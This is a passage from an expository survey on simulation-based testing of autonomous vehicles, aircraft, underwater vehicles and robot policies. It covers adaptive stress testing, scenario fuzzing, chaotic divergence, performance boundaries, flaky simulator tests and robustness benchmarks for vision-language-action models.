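### Pedestrians and flight plans

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h). The search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of them. The car used a deliberately simple driving program that ignored anyone who wasn't yet on the road.

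The search found collisions from all three starting arrangements. In one, the pedestrian walked straight ahead with almost no disturbance, and the car didn't react until she stepped off the kerb. This was the most likely of the collisions and the only one that showed a fault in the car. The group suggests fixing it by making the car monitor the area beyond the kerb.

Deep reinforcement learning found higher-scoring collisions than tree search every time. Compared with a single tree search, it needed roughly a sixth as many simulation steps in one arrangement and a sixteenth as many in another, but about 43 times as many in the third, where the collision was easy to find. The group reports that it needed less than 1% as many steps, but this overstates the difference because they multiplied tree search's average by 100 to represent the steps needed for confidence in its results.

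The reward formula also affects which failure the search returns. In the study, Koren and colleagues replaced the log-probability with −log(1 + *M*), where *M* measures how far a disturbance is from its average, in standard deviations. In the drone example, this gives a penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.6 for the single strong gust and 4 × log 2.5 ≈ 3.7 for the four moderate ones. The search would therefore return the single strong gust, even though that run is 33 times less likely.

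In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested software from a commercial system still in development. The software turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. As the test oracle, they used a simple invariant, that the length of each turn must agree with the length calculated from its angle and radius. A run failed if the two differed by more than a small tolerance.

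The search chose twelve waypoints and the wind at each for flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The group compared it with three alternatives, giving each method 5,000 runs:

| Method | Failures found |
|---|---|
| Routes sampled from a navigation database | 0 |
| Random waypoints | 5 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 |

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of tests, keeps the ones closest to failure, and shifts the sampling distribution towards them before drawing the next batch. Adaptive stress testing found one failure in which two waypoints were only 486 feet apart and the predicted turn continued about 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

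The absence of failures on routes from the navigation database could mean that the usual tests were too weak to find this defect, or that the defect appears only with flight plans that hardly anyone would enter. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Evolutionary search and scenario fuzzing

Adaptive stress testing builds a run one disturbance at a time, while *evolutionary search* treats a whole scenario as a list of numbers and improves a collection of these lists over many rounds. In a genetic algorithm, the best-known version, the program runs and scores every scenario and keeps the best ones. It then makes new scenarios by combining parts of the ones it kept and changing some of their values at random. If one scenario has a dangerous walking speed and another has dangerously low friction, combining them may produce a collision that neither caused alone.

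This method needs no probabilities, so it's easier to set up. For the same reason, it may return a scenario that almost never occurs, unless the tester includes likelihood in the score.

In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* (2026), Hickey and Vlahopoulos used a genetic algorithm to test a simulated convoy in which one vehicle follows another. The algorithm varied the start, duration and size of three kinds of fault in the follower's GPS: a loss of data, a constant error in position, and an error that grows over time. They altered the data in transit, as ASTAA does. Each run's score measured how far the follower's path, speed and smoothness differed from those in a fault-free run, so a mission that the follower only just completed scored differently from a clean one.

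The faults made the follower leave its path, fall too far behind, run out of time or complete its mission badly. In the last round, a constant error of 1.1 metres combined with a drift of 0.1 metres per second was enough to cause failure. The drift raises the error to 2.1 metres after 10 seconds and 7.1 metres after a minute, so the vehicle's position may have been wrong by much more than 1.1 metres when it failed, and the duration matters as much as the initial offset. Hickey and Vlahopoulos report that the search found many more failure conditions than random injection, and that the failures caused by drift resembled behaviour observed in testing with GPS errors.

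*Scenario fuzzing* uses a similar loop but usually starts with existing scenarios and mutates them. Unlike the simplest fuzzing, it uses the results of earlier runs to guide the changes. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) applied it to the part of Baidu's Apollo that decides where the car should go. They first extracted from the code 80 possible transitions between driving situations, such as from following a lane to stopping at a stop sign. Their program combined these with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles and mutated that behaviour from one round to the next. A run failed if the car crashed, got stuck or didn't complete its route.

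Of 20,635 tests, 520 produced hazardous behaviour. The tests exercised about 84% of the planner's functions but only 63% of the possible outcomes of its decisions. Reading the code helps a tester target parts that random traffic rarely reaches, but the tester has to repeat much of that work for a different planner.

### Accidents that no system could avoid

Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collisions in two of their three arrangements, because she turned towards the car. They concede that such collisions don't help the car's designers improve it. Some of the ACAS X failures were similar. Two aircraft flew level at different altitudes until they were about to pass. Then one suddenly accelerated towards the other, too late for any instruction to help.

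Maximising likelihood reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If every collision from a given starting point requires reckless behaviour, the search returns the most likely of those collisions, which still involves reckless behaviour.

Koren and colleagues propose counting only collisions the car is responsible for, which requires a formal rule for assigning blame. The required gap that Humeniuk and colleagues used for motorway driving is such a rule. For the comparison with TCAS, Lee and colleagues instead added a heavy penalty whenever a pilot accelerated hard against an instruction, because the developers already knew about failures of this kind and wanted to see others.

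A rule like this can also hide real faults. ACAS X resolved most of the encounters in which a pilot at first flew against its instruction. If a later version resolved fewer, a search that avoided all such encounters would not reveal the decline. Whether a failure is unavoidable also depends on the design. ACAS X could prevent some of the sudden-manoeuvre failures by intervening earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts.

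Another solution is to limit what the search can do. Some earlier tests of ships' collision-avoidance systems let the program steer another ship continuously, which could make that ship chase the tested one with abrupt turns. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) let the program choose at most five new waypoints for each of two other ships. Each waypoint could change the ship's course by no more than 30 degrees, and the reward discouraged large differences between successive changes. The ships could still approach from awkward directions, but they moved more like ordinary traffic.

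The collision-avoidance system in this study could respond to only one ship at a time, which was a known weakness. After training, the search caused a collision with the tested ship in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on. A version without memory of earlier observations caused collisions in 58, and one with a different learning algorithm did so in 54. Memory should help because the simulator hides part of its state, but the ten-situation difference could be chance, and the versions with and without memory earned nearly identical rewards during training. The group reports that the trained search also worked in other encounters and against another version of the collision-avoidance system.

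These results don't show that every collision was avoidable, because the group counted any collision between the tested ship and another as a failure. The failure a search returns is also the most likely one only according to the tester's model of the disturbances, and that model has a weaker basis here than in the aircraft study. Lee and colleagues took their pilots' behaviour from a model based on radar records, whereas the ship researchers assumed that small changes of course are more likely than large ones.

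### The same failure many times

Moss and colleagues note that many of the 4,394 failures in the flight-management study came from two identical waypoints in a row and that some differed only slightly, so there were fewer defects than failures. After about 500 runs, the search began to concentrate on failures it had already found, and almost every later run failed. The method is meant to do this, since it looks for the most likely version of a failure, but concentrating on known failures leaves little time to look for different ones.

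Testers can design a search to favor variety. Hickey and Vlahopoulos designed their genetic algorithm to reward severe failures, test cases that differed from one another, and an even spread across the types of failure. Otherwise the search could have focused entirely on whichever GPS fault was easiest to exploit. Go-Explore, one of the search methods that Sitorus and colleagues list for adaptive stress testing, keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached and starts new runs from them. This method also helps when the miss distance gives little guidance.

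A simpler method is to start from many different situations, as Lee and colleagues did with their 2,700 encounters. Keeping the ten best runs from each search gives less variety, because the second-best run may be almost the same as the best. A tester can also exclude a failure after finding it and search again. In the flight-management study, that would mean forbidding waypoints within a mile of each other.

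Someone still has to group the failures by cause, whichever search method finds them. Kim and colleagues sorted their 520 hazardous behaviours into 156 distinct cases and then, by manual analysis, into 15 root causes, an average of about 35 failures per cause. A method that finds 100 failures with 20 causes may be more useful to a developer than one that finds 1,000 failures with two causes.

### Failures that exist only in the simulator

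A search takes advantage of whatever raises its score, including mistakes in the simulator. In real aircraft, ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic well before it tells them to climb or descend, and a pilot who has had this warning is less likely to turn towards the other aircraft. The simulator left out this effect, so Lee and colleagues conclude that some of the failures would be even rarer than their model predicted. In another failure, the aircraft started in positions so odd that the group didn't know how the aircraft could have reached them.

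If a simulator has errors that make failure easier, a search concentrates on them, while random sampling encounters them only by chance. The search's results therefore need more checking.

The usual way to check a failure is to repeat it in a more detailed simulator, but running the whole search there can take too long. If a search needs 100,000 runs, a simple simulator that takes a hundredth of a second per run finishes in about 17 minutes, while a detailed one that takes a minute per run needs about 69 days. It therefore makes sense to search in the simple simulator and rerun only the failures in the detailed one.

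A failure found in the simple simulator may not reappear at first in the detailed one, because small differences between the two build up during a run. The Backward Algorithm, which Sitorus and colleagues also list, can help. The tester starts the detailed simulator just before the moment of failure, where only a few disturbances remain to be chosen, and searches for a way to make the system fail from there. The tester then moves the starting point back a little at a time until the search can produce the failure from the beginning of the run. If it can't, the failure may depend on an error in the simple simulator, or the search may have missed the right adjustment.

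Checking the simple simulator's failures in a detailed simulator can remove false ones, but it can't recover failures that the simple simulator missed. If the simple simulator doesn't model glare, the search will never find a camera failure caused by a low sun, so that failure will never be checked in the detailed simulator.

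## How much can behaviour change when the starting conditions barely change?

A failure found in a simple simulator can disappear in a detailed one because of small differences between the two. Small changes within one simulator, such as moving an obstacle by a centimetre or starting a vehicle a tenth of a second later, can matter just as much. Most changes of this size have almost no effect. When one has a large effect, it is usually because it changed one of the software's decisions or because the initial difference grew during the run.

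### Flipped decisions and growing differences

Suppose an underwater vehicle has enough fuel for another 2,000 metres, and its software turns it back if the estimated remaining route is longer than that. The vehicle carries on at an estimate of 1,999 metres and heads home at 2,001, even though the two runs are almost identical until the software makes that comparison. Making the estimate accurate to within 10 metres instead of 100 would cut the number of missions in which the error could change the decision to about a tenth.

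A difference can also grow gradually, without any threshold. Suppose two runs start a distance *d*₀ apart, and the gap between them grows by the same percentage every second. After *t* seconds the gap is

*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ e^(λ*t*)

The growth rate λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. If λ is 0.5 per second, a gap of 1 millimetre becomes 2.7 mm after 2 seconds, 12 mm after 5 seconds and 15 cm after 10. It reaches 1 metre when e^(0.5*t*) = 1,000, so *t* = ln(1,000)/0.5, or about 13.8 seconds. Better measurement helps much less in this case, because starting the runs 0.1 mm apart instead of 1 mm delays the 1-metre gap by only ln(10)/0.5, or 4.6 seconds.

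A tester can often tell the two mechanisms apart by halving the initial difference and running the pair again. A growing gap then takes slightly longer to reach the same size, ln(2)/0.5 ≈ 1.4 seconds longer in this example. A flipped decision produces the same sudden separation as before if the two runs still fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and no separation otherwise.

Many failures involve both a small difference that grows and a threshold that it eventually crosses. For example, a gap between two vehicles' positions that has grown to 15 cm may put one inside an obstacle's safety margin and leave the other outside it, so that only one brakes.

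### Measuring the growth

The exact definition of the exponent uses two limits, which *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) writes as

λ = lim (*t* → ∞) lim (*d*₀ → 0) (1/*t*) ln(*d*(*t*)/*d*₀)

The initial gap has to be tiny because it can't keep growing for ever, and the run has to be long because growth varies from moment to moment. Nearby runs converge if λ is negative and separate if it is positive. If they separate but stay within a limited region, the behaviour is *chaotic*.

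How long a prediction remains useful depends on λ, how accurately the tester knows the starting state, and how much error is acceptable. The same paper gives 1/λ, the *Lyapunov time*, as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless, which is too strict for many practical purposes. When λ is 0.5 per second, the Lyapunov time is 2 seconds, but a 1 mm error grows to less than 3 mm in that time.

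According to *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the simplest way to estimate λ is to run the system from two nearby starting points and apply the formula. If the gap grows from 1 mm to 20 mm in 6 seconds, λ is ln(20)/6, or about 0.5 per second. λ depends on the controller and damping as well as the machine, so new software can change λ for the same robot.

A tester who runs the pair for too long will underestimate the growth rate. Two robots in a small room, for example, can't be more than about 10 metres apart. If their gap reaches that limit early and stays there, measuring it after 100 seconds gives a rate of ln(10,000)/100, or about 0.09 per second, instead of 0.5. The usual remedy is to shrink the gap back to its original size at regular intervals and average the growth over all the intervals.

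Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method on controllers they trained with three reinforcement-learning algorithms on seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged body stand, walk or run. The simulations were deterministic, so any divergence came from the altered starting state. They began with a gap of 0.0001, reset it every 10 steps, and averaged the growth over 1,000 steps and 20 starting states.

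All three algorithms produced chaotic motion in the four tasks with more complex bodies. In one walking task, changing the initial angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees made the runs differ clearly after about 50 steps, and the total rewards varied widely as a result.

When the controllers took no action, the exponent was zero in every task. Young and Pugeault conclude that the learned controllers affect the system's stability. The comparison slightly favours inaction, because a two-legged body that does nothing presumably collapses and stays down, so it is stable without performing the task.

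### Diverging runs are not always failures

A tester who compares only the paths taken in two runs can raise false alarms and miss real failures. Two delivery robots that start a millimetre apart may pass a parked van on opposite sides and both arrive safely. Two ships may follow almost the same path, yet only one of them scrapes a rock.

Young and Pugeault found a case like that of the robots. One of their algorithms, Dreamer V3, balanced the pole well, with an average reward of 979 out of 1,000, yet the exponent for the cart and pole was positive. The cart and pole kept moving within a range that earned a high reward instead of settling in one position. The exponent for the reward was negative, so a small change at the start made no lasting difference to how well the controller performed.

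Divergence causes problems even when every run is safe. Testers and people working near such a machine can't predict where it will be a minute later. Testers also can't check a new software version by comparing its path with a recorded one, because even the old version might not follow that path again.

Developers can train a controller to diverge less. Dreamer V3 learns a model that predicts what will happen next, and these predictions are partly random. Young and Pugeault had it predict three futures from each starting point and added a penalty for the differences between them. This lowered the exponent in six of the seven tasks but made it negative in only one, so most of the controllers remained chaotic. When they added noise to the controllers' observations, the new version did better than the original in four of six tasks and about the same in the other two. Without noise, it earned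 somewhat less reward in three of the seven tasks, including running. They trained only three controllers per task and tested none on a real robot.

### Performance boundaries

The exponent describes how fast nearby runs separate, but a tester usually wants to know where in the scenario space the outcome changes. A *performance boundary* is a region where a small change in scenario parameters causes a large change in outcome. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to find these boundaries.

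*Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) begins with a vehicle that has to reach a waypoint, avoid obstacles and keep enough fuel to return to a recovery point. When one obstacle's horizontal coordinate is 0.80, the vehicle collides. Changing the coordinate by 0.01, to 0.79, gives the vehicle slightly more room and it avoids the collision, but its software estimates that the way round is too long for the remaining fuel, so it abandons the waypoint and turns back.

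The team wanted to save money on trials at sea. If simulations show that a vehicle will almost certainly succeed or almost certainly fail in a scenario, testing that scenario at sea reveals little. A scenario near a boundary is more informative, because the simulation is least reliable there. The tool works in three stages.

The tester chooses the parameters to vary and draws up a *score tree*. Its top level has two yes-or-no scores, one for completing the mission and one for safety. The mission score has scores below it for reaching the waypoints, carrying out tasks and transmitting data. The safety score has scores below it for avoiding obstacles and no-go areas and for reaching the recovery point. These lower scores depend on measured quantities, such as the closest distance to an obstacle. The two top scores give four possible outcomes: the vehicle achieves both goals, only the mission,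 only safety, or neither.

RAPT runs an initial batch of scenarios and fits a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that predicts the scores from the parameters much faster than the simulator can calculate them. It uses this model to choose the next batch, favouring places where outcomes vary and earlier samples are sparse, then updates the model and repeats.

Suppose only one coordinate varies, from 0 to 1, and the tester has run the scenario at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The vehicle avoids the obstacle in the first four runs and hits it in the last, so a boundary lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining interval narrows it from 0.2 to about 0.006 in five more runs. An evenly spaced grid that fine would need 160 runs. But testing only between 0.7 and 0.9 would miss any collision zone between 0.3 and 0.5, so RAPT also favours places far from earlier samples.

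With two or more parameters, the boundary is a line or a surface instead of a point, so finding it takes many more runs. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) shows the surrogate model for an artificial system with two parameters. The model showed the boundaries only vaguely after 50 samples and much more sharply after 550.

When the runs are complete, RAPT groups the scenarios by outcome. It then looks for scenarios from different groups that are each other's nearest neighbours, and ranks these pairs by how close the two scenarios are. The tester gets a list of near-identical scenarios with different outcomes, like the pair at 0.79 and 0.80. Because the scenarios in each pair differ so little, the tester has few possible explanations to check.

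RAPT can find a boundary between two acceptable behaviours, such as visiting the survey areas in different orders. It can do this because it doesn't need a single score for how close a run came to failing and doesn't look for the most likely failure, as adaptive stress testing does. Mullins reports that naval testing facilities used the tool and that the developers tried some of its scenarios on a real vehicle at the US Navy's test range in Keyport. These trials covered five boundaries, including one between avoiding and entering a no-go area and others where the vehicle abandoned part of its mission.

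A system can have a boundary without being defective. A vehicle with limited fuel has to turn back at some point, so there must be a place where a small change in the route makes it do so. Mullins and colleagues consider a sharp boundary desirable, because a blurred one means chance decides the outcome over a wide range of scenarios. Whether a boundary is dangerous depends on the outcomes on either side. It is a sensible limit if the vehicle completes its mission on one side and returns safely on the other, but the vehicle is brittle if it hits a rock instead of returning.

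The score tree also determines which boundaries the tool can find. Without a fuel score, RAPT won't detect a small change in the starting conditions that doubles fuel use. But adding every possible score would spread the search's runs over too many boundaries.

### How noise blurs a boundary

The first version of RAPT assumed that a scenario would always have the same outcome. To find out what happens when outcomes vary, Mullins and colleagues added random ocean currents to the simulation, along with drift in the navigation system's estimate of the vehicle's position. They generated 40,000 scenarios with five parameters: the start time, the latitude and longitude of an obstacle, and the latitude and longitude of a no-go area. They ran each scenario 10 times.

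The vehicle had to explore two small areas and return. Its sonar could detect the obstacle but not the no-go area, so the vehicle had to rely on its estimated position to stay out. Its route planner did not allow for errors in that estimate. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely on the first run, missed a survey area on the second and entered the no-go area on the third.

With noise, the probability of a safe run changed gradually as the no-go area moved north, so the boundary between success and failure was no longer sharp. If that probability is *p*, the variance of the pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at *p* = 0.5. The team could therefore locate the boundary by looking for the scenarios with the most mixed results.

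A separate experiment tested how well RAPT's adaptive sampling works when boundaries are blurred. It used artificial systems with known boundaries, where the chance of a wrong outcome was one half on the boundary and fell with distance from it. The experiment compared RAPT's sampling with a Sobol design, which spreads samples evenly. One measure was the share of samples within 0.01 units of the true boundary, and another was how much of the boundary the samples covered.

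The adaptive method did better when there was little noise, but its advantage shrank as the blurred region widened. When the standard deviation of that region reached 0.35, the adaptive method spread its samples the same way as the Sobol design. Outcomes varied everywhere by then, so there was no particular region to focus on. The experiment used simple artificial systems, so testers cannot directly apply 0.35 as a limit for a real vehicle.

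Noise also produces false boundaries. Suppose every scenario in some region fails half the time. If RAPT runs each scenario once, two neighbouring scenarios will have different outcomes with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, even though both are equally likely to fail. As the team increased the navigation drift in the underwater simulation, RAPT eventually classified the entire test space as a boundary.

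The solution was to group runs by measured quantities, such as distance to the waypoint, as well as by pass or fail. A vehicle that drifts and misses its target by 20 metres still gets much closer than one that turned back early. The boundaries based on distances to the waypoint and recovery point stayed in place even when the drift was so large that the vehicle consistently missed its target.

The two methods also found different kinds of pairs. In a pair based on pass or fail, the vehicle took almost the same path in both runs but touched the no-go area in one. In a pair based on distances, the vehicle turned for home at a different point in each run. A developer might correct the first problem with more accurate navigation or a wider safety margin, but would have to examine the rule for turning back to fix the second.

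### Why the same test can give different results

Some nondeterminism is deliberate. Sensors and human drivers behave unpredictably, so a realistic simulator adds random sensor errors and chooses other drivers' actions at random. The software under test may also make random choices. For example, Orona, a lift manufacturer, has software that uses a genetic algorithm to decide which lift answers each call, so the same passengers can get different lifts when a tester repeats a simulated day.

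Other variation is accidental. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) lists several sources, including message delays and variation in how long a neural network takes to process an image and in the order in which a computer runs parallel tasks. For example, a steering command calculated from an image can arrive slightly later in one run than in another, after the vehicle has travelled further.

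Even the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each addition. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The last digit of a computed position may therefore change if two parallel tasks finish in a different order. A difference of 10⁻¹⁶ metres that grows exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per second would reach 1 metre after about 74 seconds.

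Many driving simulators rely on engines made for video games, which run calculations in parallel for speed. As a result, a car may end up a millimetre further to the left than it did in the previous run. A player won't notice the difference, but it could lead to a collision in a test.

### How often do repeated simulations change the verdict?

Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the test or the software. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured flakiness in two widely used driving simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. They combined these with four driving programs in five test setups and ran each randomly generated test 10 times. In four of the setups, they checked whether the car stayed in its lane, kept its distance from other vehicles, kept its distance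 from pavements and fixed objects, and reached its destination. The table gives the share of flaky tests for whichever requirement had the most.

| Simulator and driving program | Tests | Highest share of flaky tests |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA with its built-in program | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA with Pylot | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA with Transfuser | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG with its built-in program | 1,000 | 74% |
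| BeamNG with its built-in program, lane-keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and the same driving program. Even for lane-keeping alone, which the two setups measured slightly differently, the shares were about 67% and 1%. A simulator therefore has no single rate of flakiness. Small differences have many more chances to change the outcome in traffic than on an empty road.

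In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios 10 times each and found that 31.3% were potentially flaky. They counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations changed between runs, even if the car failed every time, for example by running one red light in some runs and two in others. Their rate is therefore not directly comparable with those in the table.

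One scenario had four different endings. The car met another car at a four-way junction and either passed through safely, got stuck facing it, collided with it, or got stuck and then hit both that car and a motorcyclist. A tester who ran the scenario once could have reported any of these.

*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, tested 220 shorter scenarios in a newer version of CARLA and found that 43.6% were flaky. Avoiding collisions with other vehicles was among the requirements most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. This suggests that a simulator can be almost perfectly repeatable, but it doesn't show that switching to MetaDrive would eliminate the flakiness seen in CARLA, because the MetaDrive tests used a different driving program and simpler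 roads without pedestrians.

Ten runs also miss some flaky scenarios. If a scenario fails 5% of the time, 10 runs have only about a 40% chance of including a failure, so all these studies probably underestimate how many scenarios can give more than one verdict.

### Should testers discard flaky tests?

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its test cases were flaky and excludes them from its data. Excluding them makes sense if the failures come from simulator errors, but not if the car really does fail some of the time.

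Amini and colleagues checked this by watching videos of 40 flaky tests. The simulator showed something physically impossible in only one, when the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11 others, vehicles became unstable, for example by suddenly turning in circles. The remaining 28 showed ordinary variation, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and narrowly avoided it in others. Discarding all 40 tests would have hidden many possible faults in the driving software.

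The group also compared running each random test once with running it 10 times and keeping the worst result. Wherever there were failures to find, the repeated tests exposed between 12 and 888 more, depending on the setup and the requirement. This shows that a single run can miss a failure. Because the repeated tests used 10 times as many simulations, the comparison doesn't show that repeating tests is a better use of time than trying new scenarios.

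Researchers trained a program to predict from one run whether a test's score would vary noticeably if the test were repeated. A tester could then repeat only the tests it flags. The program scored between 82% and 96% in three setups on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 100% is perfect.

Testers can also use a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes "digital siblings", a method that generates tests on two simulators and prioritises those with the same outcome on both. But agreement is weak evidence if the tester runs each test only once on each simulator, because a scenario that fails half the time on each will give matching results half the time by chance.

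### How many repeats are enough?

If a scenario fails 20% of the time, it passes five independent runs in a row with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. A tester who runs it five times therefore has about a one-in-three chance of missing the problem.

The calculation is the same as for random scenarios, except that the scenario's own failure rate *q* replaces the failure region's share *p*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs, (1 − *q*)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so

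*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*)

| Chance that one run fails | Chance that five runs all pass | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

The tester doesn't know *q* in advance, so the choice of *n* depends on the smallest failure rate that would matter. Fourteen runs may be enough for a robot that might drop a parcel, but even 299 may be too few for one that might hit a person. A tester who only wants to know whether a scenario can fail can stop at the first failure, which takes five runs on average when *q* is 20%.

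Estimating the failure rate takes more runs than finding one failure. Two failures in 10 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56% for the true rate. Twenty failures in 100 runs narrow this to about 13% to 29%. Repeating every scenario 100 times would take too long, so it makes sense to concentrate the repeats near performance boundaries, where the verdict is most uncertain.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If timing causes the failure and the tester does all 14 runs on an idle computer, every run may pass even though the same software fails regularly on a busy one.

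### Fixed seeds, replay and shorter tests

Fixing the random seed is useful for debugging, but a tester looking for failures should use a different seed for each run and record it. Otherwise all 14 runs may repeat the same sensor errors and the same choices by other drivers, and reveal little more than one run would.

A seed controls only the randomness that programmers put in deliberately. It doesn't control message delays or the order in which parallel tasks run, so a simulator can give different results with the same seed. A seed may also stop reproducing a failure after the software changes. If the new version draws one extra random number early in the run, every later draw from the same sequence shifts by one place, and the vehicle encounters different conditions.

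Replaying a log avoids both problems by giving a component the same recorded messages each time, though the component's behaviour can still vary if it makes random choices or runs tasks in parallel. A tester can use replay to check that a repaired detector now recognises a pedestrian in the recorded images. The tester needs a new simulation to find out whether the car stops in time, because a recording doesn't change when the car moves differently.

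Flakiness is a particular problem for delta debugging, which removes a part only if the failure still occurs without it. Suppose the failure occurs in 60% of runs. Removing an irrelevant part doesn't change that rate, but a single run will miss the failure 40% of the time, so delta debugging may wrongly keep the part. It may also remove a part that matters if the failure happens to occur once without it.

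Valle and colleagues run shortened tests several times and compare the results statistically with the original failure. Repeating every check would take too long, so one of their methods provisionally accepts promising deletions from the test, saves intermediate versions in case it needs to go back, and does the full set of repeats only when necessary. They tried their methods on Orona's lift software, where a test can include thousands of passengers over a simulated day, and on a small rover controlled by a neural network.

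The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. The group's explanation is that the deleted parts had added random variation unrelated to the failure. A shorter run also gives small differences less time to grow. But a method that keeps the versions that failed most often will sometimes keep one that failed often by chance, so a tester should measure the final version's failure rate on new runs.

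## How do learned perception and control hold up under small variations?

A learned system can fail even when its task hasn't changed. If someone knocks a robot's camera a few degrees out of line, the bowl and plate in front of it haven't moved, but every image now differs slightly from the robot's training images. Testers measure the effect of such changes by holding the task fixed and varying one condition at a time.

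### Changing one factor at a time

Much of the recent work tests *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. Such a network is a *policy*, a learned rule for choosing actions. Most of these tests build on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks such as "put the bowl on the plate". The best models complete more than 95% of these tasks. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see.

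To test what else a policy can handle, the tester runs it on the unchanged tasks, then alters one factor by a set amount and reruns the same tasks with the same success check. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 alterations at three strengths to 40 tasks, with five random seeds. That made 40 × 22 × 3 × 5 = 13,200 altered runs per model, each paired with an unaltered run of the same task and seed. Because the models start from different success rates, the paper also divides each model's success rate after the change by its rate before. For example, the widely used model π0.5 fell from 97.0% to 62.7%, so it retained 62.7/97.0, or about 65%, of its original success rate.

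As with the tasks that AIProbe generates, the tester has to check that the altered task is still possible. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered only the robot's hardware and setup, and checked that at least one tested model, or a controller given the details of the alteration, had solved each condition.

A test can also change less or more than the tester intended. Many robot arms have a second camera on the wrist, so a policy keeps one familiar view if the tester moves only the main camera. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore masks the wrist camera during both training and testing. According to *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), instructions in the LIBERO-Plus benchmark end with an extra label such as "table 1" whenever the test varies something other than language. A test of new backgrounds therefore also changes the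 wording slightly.

### Which factors matter most

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three of the models completed.

| Factor | What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera | Up to twice as far away, 15–75° around the scene, or turned by 2–10° | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
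| Arm's starting pose | Joint angles changed by 0.1–0.5 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Object placement | Extra objects, or the target moved | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Wording | Longer or indirect instructions | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | New surfaces and walls | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | Blur or fog | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |

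The joint angles are presumably in radians, which would make the changes about 6 to 29 degrees. Across the ten models, changes to the camera and the arm's starting pose reduced performance the most. Both alter the geometry of the task, whereas new lighting or a new tabletop alters only its appearance.

Having a wrist camera explains part of the difference between models. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one completed only 16.8% of the tasks after a camera change. Three models with a wrist camera still completed between 43% and 67% of the tasks when the main camera was blacked out, but almost none when both cameras were.

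Fei and colleagues call these changes modest, but a camera moved 75 degrees around the scene gives a very different view. Their final benchmark also excludes the altered tasks that all or most of their models had solved, so its scores are lower than they would be on a random selection of changes. The benchmark's five difficulty levels reflect how many of four older models failed a task, not the size of the change. *SimpleMemVLA* reports a fall from 90.5% at level 1 to 56.3% at level 5 and describes it as graded degradation. The fall shows that the newer model tends to struggle with the same tasks as the older ones, but not how its performance declines as a camera moves further away.

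### How small a change is enough?

Cui and colleagues set their five levels of change by physical size. At the lowest, they turned the main camera by 2 degrees or moved the robot's base by 1 cm and 2 degrees. At the highest, they turned the camera by 25 degrees or moved the base by 15 cm and 25 degrees. Averaged over eight models and all the factors, the lowest level reduced success only slightly, from 93.2% to 91.4%. Success fell to 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at the next four levels.

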